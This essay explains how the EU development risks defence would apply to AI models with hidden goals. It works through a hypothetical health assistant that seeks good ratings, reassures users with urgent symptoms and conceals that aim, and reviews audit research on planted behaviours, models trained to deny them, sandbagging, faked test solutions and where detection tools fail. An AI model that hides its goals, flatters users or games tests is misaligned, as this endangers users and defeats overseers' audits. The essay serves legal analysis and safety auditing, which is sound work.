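# Proving in court that hidden goals in AI models could not have been detected

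## The legal defence and the hidden goals it would cover

Product liability law determines who pays when a defective product injures someone. In the European Union this liability is strict, which means a producer owes compensation for harm its defective product causes even if the producer was careful at every step. But the producer is not liable if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risks defence, and it dates from 1985. From 9 December 2026, EU law expressly extends it and the other product liability rules to software, and so to AI systems.

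This defence seems to suit one kind of defect in AI models, the hidden goal, which is an aim that a model pursues across situations and does not disclose when asked. Methods for finding hidden goals are new and imperfect, so a developer whose model has injured someone might argue that no method that existed at the time would have revealed the defect. The developer would have to prove this to a judge, using expert evidence about a field whose experts disagree.

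### Liability without fault, and the exception

The current rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The Directive requires member states to write its rules into their own law, so an injured person sues in a national court under the national version. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove fault. A product is defective if it fails to provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts measure this by what the public at large may expect, not by what the particular buyer hoped for. In very technical cases, if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect, and the producer may then try to rebut the presumption. The Directive lists having to explain the inner workings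 of an AI system as an example of such difficulty.

Once defect, damage and causation are established, the burden of proof moves to the producer. Article 11(1) lists several exemptions, including the development risks defence in point (e). For this defence, the producer must prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defectiveness to be discovered. Because the standard is objective, the company's own ignorance is no excuse. The company is judged against the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, a test that goes back to the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997).

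Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), which the new Directive replaces, the defence depended on what could be known when the producer put the product into circulation. The 2024 text adds the period during which the product was within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still supply software updates still has control. Unlike a toaster, which leaves its maker's control at the factory gate or soon after, a model that runs on the developer's own servers may never leave the developer's control.

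The 1985 Directive did not mention software, and lawyers argued for decades about whether it counted as a product. Under the 2024 Directive, software is a product whether it is stored on a device or accessed through the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The 2024 Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

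The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December" but kept only products placed on the market before 9 December under the 1985 Directive, so neither directive covered a product launched on that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* sets out the correction that closed this gap, and the Official Journal published the correction in May 2026. Models already on sale remain under the 1985 Directive at least until their developers substantially modify them, because the 2024 Directive treats a substantially modified product as newly made available.

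The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament was still split in October 2026 over bringing it back. For now, AI is covered by the general product liability rules.

### Where the defence came from

The defence grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* recounts that a German company sold the drug over the counter as a sedative from 1957, and doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for nausea. About 4,000 babies in Germany had malformations as a result. The case is an awkward origin for a rule about undiscoverable defects because, on the same account, the company had run no animal or human trials before selling the drug. But it forced legislators to decide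 who should pay for harm from dangers that science had not yet recognised.

The European Commission's first draft of the Product Liability Directive, in 1976, made producers liable even for defects that nobody could have detected. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed an exemption for those defects, but a revised draft later that year went back to full liability. The 1985 Directive compromised by including the exemption as a defence and letting each member state opt out of it. It also ordered a review after ten years, when the Council would decide whether to repeal the defence. The defence survived, and when the Commission consulted on a new Directive, most stakeholders opposed dropping it. The 2024 Directive has a narrower opt-out, under which member states may keep existing exclusions of the defence or introduce new ones for specific categories of product. Izquierdo Grau thinks that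 for AI the defence should be removed, or that courts should read it very restrictively, because otherwise producers could avoid liability on the ground that their systems are unpredictable.

No court appears to have ruled on the defence for an AI model, so a developer that raised it over a hidden goal would have no AI precedent to rely on. No court could yet have ruled under the 2024 text, because as of early December 2026 it does not apply to any product. Advocate Magazine's *Products liability in the European Union* describes the defence as rarely tested in European courts, even under the older law. In Germany, no producer is known to have succeeded with it in forty years of practice, according to Wagner (2026), *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion written for the German parliament. The German bill it discusses keeps the defence, along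 with an existing exclusion for genetically modified products. Claims against AI companies are multiplying in the United States, but they fall under American law, and some end before judgment. The chatbot company Character.AI, for example, settled, as Stan (2026) notes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*.

### What a hidden goal is and how training can produce one

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its developer first adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. People or other programs then score the model's answers, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. No one writes a goal into the model at any stage. The scores depend only on the answers, and quite different internal computations can produce the same answer.

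Suppose a developer wants a consumer health assistant to give accurate advice and trains it partly on users' ratings. In most conversations accurate advice also earns good ratings, so a model that aims at accuracy and a model that aims at ratings would score about the same, and training would do little to favour one over the other. When the two aims conflict, the scores can favour the model that aims at ratings, because a frightened user may well rate reassurance higher than an instruction to go to hospital tonight.

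The same pressure can explain why the goal stays hidden. A user who asks the assistant what it is trying to do will probably prefer "give you accurate information" to "get a good rating from you", so training makes the first answer more likely whether or not it is true. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Here, saying that a model has a "goal" means that its answers tend towards one result across many different situations, and that they change when the route to that result changes.

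Three other causes of bad advice are easy to confuse with a hidden goal, and they matter because the defence fares differently with each:

- An ordinary error has no direction. An assistant with poor training data on heart disease will miss some emergencies and also frighten some healthy people, whereas one that aims at ratings will tend to err towards what people like to hear.
- A known limitation is something the developer has already found, such as an inability to judge rashes from photographs. A company that has documented a weakness can hardly claim that nobody was able to discover it.
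- A malicious instruction comes from outside. Someone plants text in a web page that the assistant reads, telling it to play down symptoms, and the behaviour stops when the text is gone. A hidden goal sits in the weights and goes wherever the model goes.

These cases are hard to tell apart in practice. An assistant that gives soothing answers too often may have a stable aim or may just have picked up a habit of tone, and an investigator cannot determine which from a handful of transcripts.

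### How investigators look for one

An investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour is called an alignment audit. Auditors have two broad ways of looking.

Black-box tests use only what goes into the model and what comes out. An auditor of the health assistant could describe the same chest pain in two conversations, mention in one that the user will rate the answer, and compare the advice. Repeating this with thousands of symptoms and phrasings shows whether the prospect of a rating changes the advice. Such tests are useful because they measure the advice itself, and bad advice is what injures people. But no set of test questions covers every situation users will bring, and a model may answer differently when the conversation looks like a test.

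Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour, and tests that use it are called white-box tests. As a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers. Researchers search these for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a pattern that is strong whenever the user's approval is at stake. If suppressing that pattern makes the assistant start sending people with chest pain to hospital, this is evidence that approval was driving its earlier advice. This work requires the model's weights, which the developer has but outsiders usually lack. Researchers must also judge what a pattern means, and current methods explain only part of what a large model computes.

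### The health assistant and the injured patient

Suppose that a company places the health assistant on the EU market in 2027, as a paid service on its own servers. The company tested it before release and found no hidden goal, but the assistant has one, which is to earn high ratings. A patient describes symptoms that a doctor would treat as urgent, and the assistant replies that they are harmless. The relieved patient delays treatment and suffers a lasting injury that prompt care would have prevented. The example assumes that the goal exists, which the parties in a real case would probably dispute as well.

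The outline is plausible. In July 2026 a former pastor from Florida, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung. *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026) adds that the chatbot allegedly called the symptoms "not something dangerous" and that the suit is reportedly the first of its kind. The complaint, as reported, is about inaccurate advice and does not mention a hidden goal.

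The 2024 Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health, so it covers the kind of injury the patient suffered. Whether it covers the assistant's advice is less certain. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, exclude "information" from the definition of a product. Mantrov explains in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered* that in *Krone*, a case about a newspaper's health tip that injured a reader, the Court of Justice held that harmful advice does not make the newspaper a defective product. Wagner applies this directly to AI and concludes that there is no product liability if a chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice and the user's health suffers.

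This objection from a leading scholar is serious, but the patient has a decent answer. The newspaper in *Krone* worked as a newspaper should, and the mistake was in what a person had written in it. The assistant's reply, by contrast, exists only because the software ran, and the European Union's recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". On this view, the defect is the goal in the weights, and it causes harm through the false reassurance. Wagner also concedes that the Court's main ground in *Krone*, the line between products and services, has become shaky now that the Directive covers some services. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* predicts that AI companies will rely on *Krone*, but notes that the case concerned a much simpler product. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product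 Liability Regime* concludes that at least some digital offerings of this kind will qualify as software, though it is for the Court of Justice to decide where software ends and a genuine service begins.

A German court's view of AI output helps the patient a little. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) describes an order that Munich's Regional Court made against Google in May 2026. Google's AI search summaries had contained false statements about certain publishers, and the court told the company not to repeat them. The court reasoned that the summaries combine and rewrite sources into new statements. The order is preliminary and concerns reputation, so it does not settle any question of product liability.

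The example assumes that the patient gets past this objection. If Wagner is right, a claim over advice would fail under the Directive before the court considered the development risks defence, and the patient would have to rely on other national law. The defence would still matter for AI systems that act as well as advise. If a model with a hidden goal controlled an insulin pump and gave the wrong dose, the company could not argue that the model had only provided information.

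## What the producer has to prove

If a court accepts that the health assistant's advice falls within the Directive, and the patient proves a defect, an injury and the link between them, the company is liable unless it proves an exemption. To use the development risks defence, it must identify the defect, establish the relevant time, show what scientific and technical knowledge existed and was accessible then, and prove that none of it would have revealed the defect. Because the company bears the burden of proof throughout, the patient wins if the judge cannot tell whether some published test would have worked.

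The defence also has to exist in the country where the patient sues. Luxembourg and Finland had removed it altogether when the English High Court surveyed the law in *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001), a case about transfusions infected with hepatitis C. Izquierdo Grau notes that Spain removed it for medicines and food, an exclusion that would not cover a chatbot. Member states that want to keep exclusions like these must notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026.

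### The defect is the dangerous advice

Under Article 11, the company must prove that the assistant's "defectiveness", meaning its lack of safety, was undiscoverable. The company would like to describe the defect as a hidden aim to earn high ratings, because its tests failed to find that aim. But someone who types in the symptoms of a heart attack is entitled to expect better than reassurance, and the assistant is unsafe whether the reassurance comes from a hidden goal, thin training data or its habitual tone. So if accessible tests showed the assistant reassuring people with urgent symptoms, the defence fails, even though nobody could see the goal behind the advice.

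Legal authority on the 1985 wording supports the same reading. In the blood case, both sides agreed that the defect, for this defence, was the infection itself. The judgment also quotes a German scholar, von Marschall, who saw the question as whether anyone could recognise "the defectiveness, i.e., its potential danger". On this reading, a drug company whose trials had shown liver damage could hardly rely on the defence because nobody yet understood the chemistry behind the damage.

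However, a few bad answers may not make the assistant defective. Suppose the company tested it before launch on 2,000 descriptions of urgent symptoms, and it gave false reassurance in six cases. Doctors make mistakes too, and a judge might think the public cannot expect fewer. But the finished app shows a box inviting users to rate each answer, and with that box on the screen the assistant gives false reassurance in 200 cases out of 2,000. The company could then argue that it had discovered only an ordinary error rate, not the danger that injured this patient. That argument is fair, but it may not help the company much, because the dispute becomes whether anyone could have run the same test with the rating box showing, which is much easier to think of than searching the weights for a goal.

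The patient also has to describe the defect carefully. To avoid *Krone*, the newspaper case, the patient argues that the fault lies in the software and not merely in the words it produced. But if the patient says that the defect *is* the goal, the company gets the narrow description it wanted. It would be safer to say that the software tends to reassure people who need urgent care. That tendency is a property of the software, which answers *Krone*, and it shows up in the outputs, so a black-box test can discover it.

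Evidence about the limits of testing is relevant only to the defence, where the producer carries the burden of proof. The English High Court held that the difficulty of avoiding a danger is irrelevant to whether a product is defective. To help decide whether it is, an expert describes the product and its effects in use. Evidence about what anyone could have done differently may become relevant later, under the defence. The court drew support from a German case about an exploding mineral water bottle, in which the Federal Court of Justice held that consumers expect a bottle without hairline cracks even if no technique can find them.

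### Which date counts

The 2024 text refers to knowledge at launch "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". If the maker can update a model after launch, how a court reads "or" could determine whether the maker must also prove that the defect remained undetectable during that later period.

Say the assistant goes on sale in January 2027. In June 2028 researchers publish a test that would have exposed the dangerous advice. The patient is injured in March 2029, while the assistant is still running on the company's servers. The company may have a defence if it is judged by what was known in January 2027, but it has none if it is judged by what was known in early 2029.

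The company will read "or" as a choice, so that proof about either time is enough. *Providing a Fairer and More Effective Apportionment of Risk* (2025), advice to member states from a business lobby, the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, describes the defence as if only the launch mattered and presents it as protection against liability by hindsight. The patient will read "or" to mean that the relevant time depends on the product. A toaster would be judged by what was known on the day it was sold, while a product that stays under its maker's control would be judged by what was known throughout the period of control.

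The patient's reading is stronger. Recital 52, in the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union (2024), ties the defence to the control period and does not mention the launch. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to resolve doubts of this kind. The company's reading would also give the new words almost no effect, because they matter only if they extend what the producer must prove. Scientific knowledge rarely shrinks, so a producer that can prove a defect was undiscoverable in 2029 can nearly always prove the same for 2027, and would gain almost nothing from an option to use the later date.

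The rest of the Directive fits this too. Chambers' practitioner guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that the period for judging whether a product is defective now runs until the product leaves its maker's control. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, says this softens the old rule that courts assess a defect strictly as of the product's launch. It would be odd to judge the defect by one period and its discoverability by an earlier date. Izquierdo Grau, writing about nearly identical words in the 2022 proposal, accepted that they require a retrospective view and worried that this makes a producer's diligence harder to judge.

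The text does not specify when the period ends. Read literally, it continues after the patient's injury because the company still controls the assistant, so a test published in 2030 would count against the company in a case about an injury in 2029. A court would probably end the period at the injury, since later knowledge could not have prevented it.

The goal may not have existed at launch and may instead have come from an update. Suppose it arose when the company retrained the assistant in 2028. Article 11(1)(c) exempts a producer that proves the defect probably appeared after the product went on the market, but Article 11(2) removes that exemption if the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control. Article 11(2) removes only the exemption in point (c), so the development risks defence in point (e) remains available for software.

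The patient can still use Article 11(2) to argue that knowledge after launch should count. If only knowledge at launch counted, the company could say that no test in January 2027 could have found a goal that did not yet exist. Every defect introduced by an update would then be undiscoverable by definition, and producers would regain under point (e) the excuse that Article 11(2) denies them under point (c).

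Even on the company's own reading, the launch date can change. Under recital 40, a product that is substantially modified, through a software update or an AI system's continuous learning, counts as newly made available when the modification happens. Product safety rules decide what is substantial. Where they set no threshold, the Directive treats a modification as substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new, different or greater hazard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a similar three-part test in the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, and argues that it suits firmware updates and separate patches much better than systems that adapt continuously. A company that adjusts its assistant every few weeks may be unable to tell which adjustment changed the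 date, so it would be prudent to treat each release as a new launch and keep evidence for all of them.

### What knowledge counts

The test for this step comes from *Commission v United Kingdom*, a case the European Commission brought over the wording of the defence in Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987. Under the Act, the defence depended on whether a producer of the same kind of product might be expected to have discovered the defect. The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because a company could escape liability by taking the precautions normal in its industry. The Commission lost because it had not shown that British courts would apply the Act in that way. In reaching that decision, the European Court of Justice explained what the defence requires.

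Industry practice does not matter, because the law presumes that the producer knew the most advanced science and technology of the day, whichever industry it came from. It therefore does not help the company to show that every other maker of health chatbots used the same standard question sets. If a university group had published a better method, the law treats the company as knowing about it, even if none of its staff had read the paper.

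The Court added one condition in the producer's favour, that the knowledge must have been accessible. It took this from Advocate General Tesauro, the adviser who gave the Court a reasoned opinion before it ruled. Tesauro compared a study by an American university researcher in an international English-language journal with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that never leaves the region. He was otherwise strict with producers, and thought that even an isolated scientific opinion could make a risk foreseeable. But he considered it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable because a "brilliant Asian researcher" had found the defect. On this approach, the state of knowledge covers the information circulating in the scientific community as a whole, taking into account how far it had a realistic opportunity to circulate. The Court did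 not repeat the example, and left national courts to resolve the difficulties of applying the condition.

The Manchuria example is dated. Izquierdo Grau observes that machine translation makes it hard to plead ignorance of foreign research, and AI researchers routinely post their papers online. In AI, the knowledge that doesn't circulate is mostly what companies keep to themselves. In the blood case, the English High Court judge suggested that "Manchuria" might best be understood as unpublished research held inside a particular company's laboratory, though the court did not need to decide the point. On that view, a detection method known only to a rival developer does not count against the maker of the health assistant.

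A court would probably take a company's own unpublished research into account. The company's lawyer could argue that the research is inaccessible to the scientific community and that, because the test is objective, what the company itself knew is irrelevant. But Tesauro's reason for the exception was that a manufacturer could not realistically have come across the Manchurian study, and no manufacturer can say that about a memo from its own safety team. The objective test exists to stop producers from relying on their ignorance, so it would be perverse to let one rely on its secrecy. Still, the Court's wording does not settle the point, which could matter a good deal because AI developers do much of the research on testing models and publish only part of it.

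### Ruling out every method

The company's experts must then explain, for each accessible method, why it could not have been applied to this assistant or would not have exposed the dangerous advice. The patient's experts need only one method that the company cannot rule out. If they point to a test that the company never ran, the company must rule that out too, even if it ran five others that found nothing. The Directive does not specify how often a method must succeed before a defect "could be discovered", which leaves the parties plenty of room to argue about methods that work some of the time.

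All this happens years after the event. A patient has three years to sue from learning of the damage, the defect and the company's identity, within an outer limit of ten years from the launch, or twenty-five if the injury is slow to emerge. A court in 2035 might therefore have to decide what was discoverable in 2027. Even for ordinary products, Mondaq's *Article 7(e) of the Product Liability Directive* warns that it can be very difficult to capture the state of knowledge at a past date. In a field where detection methods change within months, a company that starts collecting its evidence when the claim arrives has probably started too late. It would want to have the following:

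- Dated records of its tests, with the prompts, the answers and the exact version of the model. These prove what the company looked for and what it saw. They cannot prove what others could have seen, and a single file of dangerous answers may sink the defence.
- Surveys of the research literature, made at launch and repeated for as long as the company controls the model. Each should list the known detection methods, what access they need and how well they had performed. This is the most direct evidence of the state of knowledge. A survey that leaves out an awkward paper will do more harm than good.
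- Preserved copies of every released version, including the weights and the settings around them. Without these, nobody can check what a method available in 2027 would have found, though later re-testing brings problems of its own.
- Reports by independent auditors. If outsiders with full access to the weights searched for dangerous behaviour and found none, that carries more weight than a failed search by the company's own staff. An audit that lasted a week, or that never covered medical advice, carries much less.

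### Disclosure and the presumptions

The company does not control which of these records the court sees. Under Article 9 of the European Union's Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain the relevant evidence the defendant holds. According to the recitals, this includes documents the defendant must create by compiling or classifying what it holds, such as a table of every pre-launch test that involved chest pain. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting access to hearings or allowing redacted documents. The company has a matching right to evidence from the patient, presumably including the full conversation and the medical records. The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform fears "fishing expeditions" by claimants with weak cases.

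The records that the company needs to prove it searched are also the patient's best chance of showing that the search found something. The company cannot safely disclose only the reassuring tests, because the court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. Presuming a defect does not by itself defeat the defence, but a judge who knows that a company withheld test results is unlikely to accept its word that the tests could not have found anything.

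The presumption for very technical cases, in Article 10(4), requires both excessive difficulty of proof and a likely defect or causal link. (The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform joins the two conditions with "or", but the Directive uses "and".) The recitals make the first condition fairly easy to meet for an AI system, because the patient has to argue that the difficulty exists but need not prove it or explain the system's particular characteristics. The patient can thus argue that the assistant is too complex for an outsider to explain, which helps obtain a presumption of defect, and the company can then argue in its defence that the assistant is too complex for anyone to have found the defect.

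Both could be right, because the two arguments concern different people. The presumption depends on the difficulties of a claimant who has the evidence produced by disclosure and perhaps one hired expert, while the defence depends on whether anyone could have found the defect using the best accessible science and full access to the model. A court can therefore accept that the patient could not have found the danger and still hold that a good laboratory could have. But a company whose experts testify that no laboratory could have found the defect can hardly deny that the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving it.

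The company faces a worse conflict if it tries to rebut the presumption. It would rely on its tests to show that the assistant was safe, and its experts would explain how thorough those tests were. To make out the defence, it would also have to show that such tests could miss a serious danger. Lawyers may plead inconsistent arguments in the alternative, but the same experts may have to support both, and any testimony that the tests were powerful would weaken the defence.

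When a court presumes a defect, it may find the assistant defective without deciding what was wrong with it. The company must then prove that this unidentified defect could not have been discovered. The natural solution is for the company itself to prove that the assistant had a hidden goal, which would explain why careful testing missed the danger. But then the company has to find the goal, or at least good evidence of it, and explain why the methods that revealed it at trial were unavailable before the injury.

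### The American counterpart

In the United States, lawyers speak of the "state of the art" rather than "development risks", and who bears the burden of proof depends on the state and the type of claim. Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, divides defects into manufacturing defects, defective designs and inadequate warnings. If a product departs from its intended design, it has a manufacturing defect, and the maker is liable however careful the maker was. For a defective design or an inadequate warning, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design, or reasonable instructions or warnings, could have reduced the product's *foreseeable* risks. Under the official comments, the claimant must show that the manufacturing community knew or should have known of the risk.

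An American patient who relied on section 2 to attack the assistant's design would therefore have to prove much of what a European producer has to disprove. As the alternative design, the patient might propose an assistant trained on doctors' assessments instead of users' ratings. In the blood case, however, the English High Court held that the Restatement's categories have no place in the Directive, under which the question is always whether the product provided the safety the public was entitled to expect.

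Some states put the burden on the manufacturer. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a manufacturer sued for failing to warn must prove that knowledge of the danger was not reasonably available or obtainable at the time. The court reasoned that the manufacturer is better placed to know the technical material in its field. A Missouri statute also puts the burden on the party that raises the defence. It makes state of the art a complete defence if the danger was not known and could not reasonably be discovered when the product entered the stream of commerce. But the defence applies only to strict liability claims for failure to warn, and the word "reasonably" makes it easier to meet than the European test, which does not include that word.

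Under the *Daubert* standard, a judge decides whether expert testimony is reliable enough to be heard. The standard applies in US federal courts and in the many state courts that have adopted it. Claims under the Directive go to national courts in Europe, which apply their own rules on expert evidence instead.

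## The producer's case: available tests would have missed the goal

To show that no accessible method would have exposed the health assistant's dangerous advice, the company's expert needs evidence of how well these methods work, whoever uses them. Some of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a hidden goal or behaviour into a model, and an investigator who does not know what they planted tries to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can calculate a detection rate, the share of cases in which the investigator identifies it.

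### AuditBench

The expert would probably begin with *AuditBench*, a benchmark from February 2026. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They used four copies for each behaviour, making 56 models in total. Some behaviours appear in almost any conversation, such as flattering the user or trying to make the user emotionally attached. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only praise to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers also trained every model not to admit its behaviour when asked.

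The investigator was also an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target model and in most settings had one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran this 16 times for each model and tool setting, so each overall success rate is based on 896 runs.

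These rules are generous to the investigator, which knew there was something to find. Nobody auditing the health assistant before launch would have known that it had a hidden goal. Even with that advantage, the investigator failed in nearly two thirds of runs when it could use only ordinary chat.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
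| Having the target write the user's messages, with a second model setting up the conversations | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the target's answer, with a second model writing them | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The best tool was text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. It helped only once a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results together.

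Tools that read the models' internal numbers did worse. Sheshadri and colleagues found that neither sparse autoencoders nor the logit lens helped much on any type of model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates each long list of internal numbers into a short list of active patterns, which researchers label by the kind of text that activates them. The logit lens uses the fact that a model processes text in layers and produces its next word only after the last layer. It converts the numbers from an earlier layer into words, as if the model had stopped there, which may reveal something the answer leaves out. Honesty steering adds a pattern to the internal numbers that researchers derive by comparing honest with deceptive answers. It made the investigation worse, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the investigator pursued those.

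Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models learned it from documents that described it, and others from example conversations that displayed it. The researchers also trained the models not to confess, using a lighter or a heavier form of training. On the document models with the lighter form, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs, averaged across tools. On the conversation models with the heavier form, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models. The company's expert would say that the health assistant belongs with the harder group, because it learned from conversations that users rated and not from documents about itself. This comparison favours the company, but it is loose, and results for planted behaviours may not carry over to goals that nobody planted.

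The expert would have to quote the right version of these figures. Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in their training data that made some models write imaginary replies from the user, so they retrained those models and repeated the experiments. Their March 2026 summary still gives about 37% for ordinary chat.

### Why useful evidence went unused

Several tools produced good evidence that did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues checked the evidence by running each tool without an investigator and having another model judge whether the output pointed towards the planted behaviour. They call the difference the tool-to-agent gap.

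Part of the problem was that the investigator often neglected one tool and was distracted by others. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. When it had Petri's summaries to read, it questioned the target model about a third as often as usual. In half of those runs, it asked about ideas it had picked up from Petri and almost never raised on its own, such as self-preservation.

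The investigator sometimes had the right evidence but did not think of the right explanation. One planted behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed active patterns related to competitive programming and its input and output formats, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this explicitly, but the investigator took it for sycophancy.

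This helps the company because a trial happens in hindsight. By 2035 everyone in the courtroom will know the assistant's goal, and the patient's expert may be able to point to a pattern in the preserved weights labelled "seeking approval" and call it obvious. The company can answer that the same pattern would have been one of hundreds in 2027, and that AuditBench shows investigators overlooking evidence of the same quality.

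But the gap comes from the investigator, and an investigator that ignores its best tool in most runs is a poor stand-in for the most advanced knowledge of the day. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model that was about four months old when AuditBench appeared. By June 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5, which is much more capable. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as investigators improve and that further work on the tools could raise the scores, but AuditBench doesn't show by how much. That uncertainty counts against the company because it bears the burden of proof.

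A human investigator may also do better. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The company would reply that five models is a tiny sample and that the saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they did. Both points are fair, but the experiment still shows that detection rates can be higher than those a small model achieves alone.

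### Where the averages mislead

Ordinary chat had an overall success rate of 35.5% in AuditBench, but it exposed some behaviours almost every time and others almost never. It found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but in one of the models with a bias against AI regulation, it found the bias in only 1 of 16.

The choice of tool mattered just as much within a single behaviour. For that same model, adding the sparse autoencoder raised the count from 1 run to 8, and text completion with a second model raised it to 15. A tool that doesn't help on average can therefore still determine the result in a particular case.

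The planted behaviour most like the health assistant's is deferring to users even when they are wrong. The company's expert could truthfully testify that ordinary chat found it in only 17 of 64 runs, but Petri found it in 41. Petri's overall score was lower than ordinary chat's, largely because its stock scenarios are mostly about sabotage, so someone who looked only at the overall scores would have left Petri out. The company has to show that even the best method for finding its own model's defect would have missed it, and an average across 14 unrelated defects is weak evidence of that.

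Two more features of AuditBench make it hard in ways that a test of the assistant would not be. The investigator had only one extra tool at a time, whereas a laboratory could use all of them and pool the findings. The investigator also did not know what sort of behaviour to look for. The maker of a health assistant knows where the danger lies and can ask about chest pain several thousand times. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of it, but it is easy to suspect that a product that gives medical advice and asks for ratings tells people what they want to hear.

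### Methods that AuditBench left out

The assistant goes on sale in January 2027, and the state of knowledge would include everything accessible by then. Several relevant methods appeared after AuditBench, and the company needs to show that each would have missed the goal.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviour. AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with this add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. (The study seems to have used the uncorrected models, so its 59% is not comparable with the 58.0% in the table.) The add-on gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. It was also tested on two models that deliberately underperform in tests, which ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. With the add-on, 33.0% of their responses reported underperformance,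 but so did 15.8% of responses from similar models without that behaviour.

The second figure, the false alarm rate, is the test's weakness. It is the share of cases without a hidden goal in which a test reports one. Shenoy and colleagues say that theirs is high, because the add-on tends to report behaviours left over from its own training. A company that received dozens of confessions, most of them untrue, might reasonably have ignored the one that revealed the hidden goal.

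They applied the add-on to a replica of a model that researchers had trained, for a 2025 auditing game, to exploit the flaws in an automated scoring system. The add-on brought out 16 of the model's 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never stated the aim behind them. The company would cite this as a failure to find a goal very like its own assistant's. However, the legal defect is the dangerous advice, so a method that lists the bad behaviours without explaining them may be enough for the patient's case.

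Another method tests for a behaviour that someone already suspects. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable numbers change. A model that already has the behaviour picks it up faster than one that does not. This distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model they were built on. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, and it learned to do so blatantly much faster than it learned to lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit, and they say its practicality is unproven. The company can also object that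 the method works only if someone already suspects the right behaviour, although false reassurance would be an obvious behaviour to test for in a health assistant.

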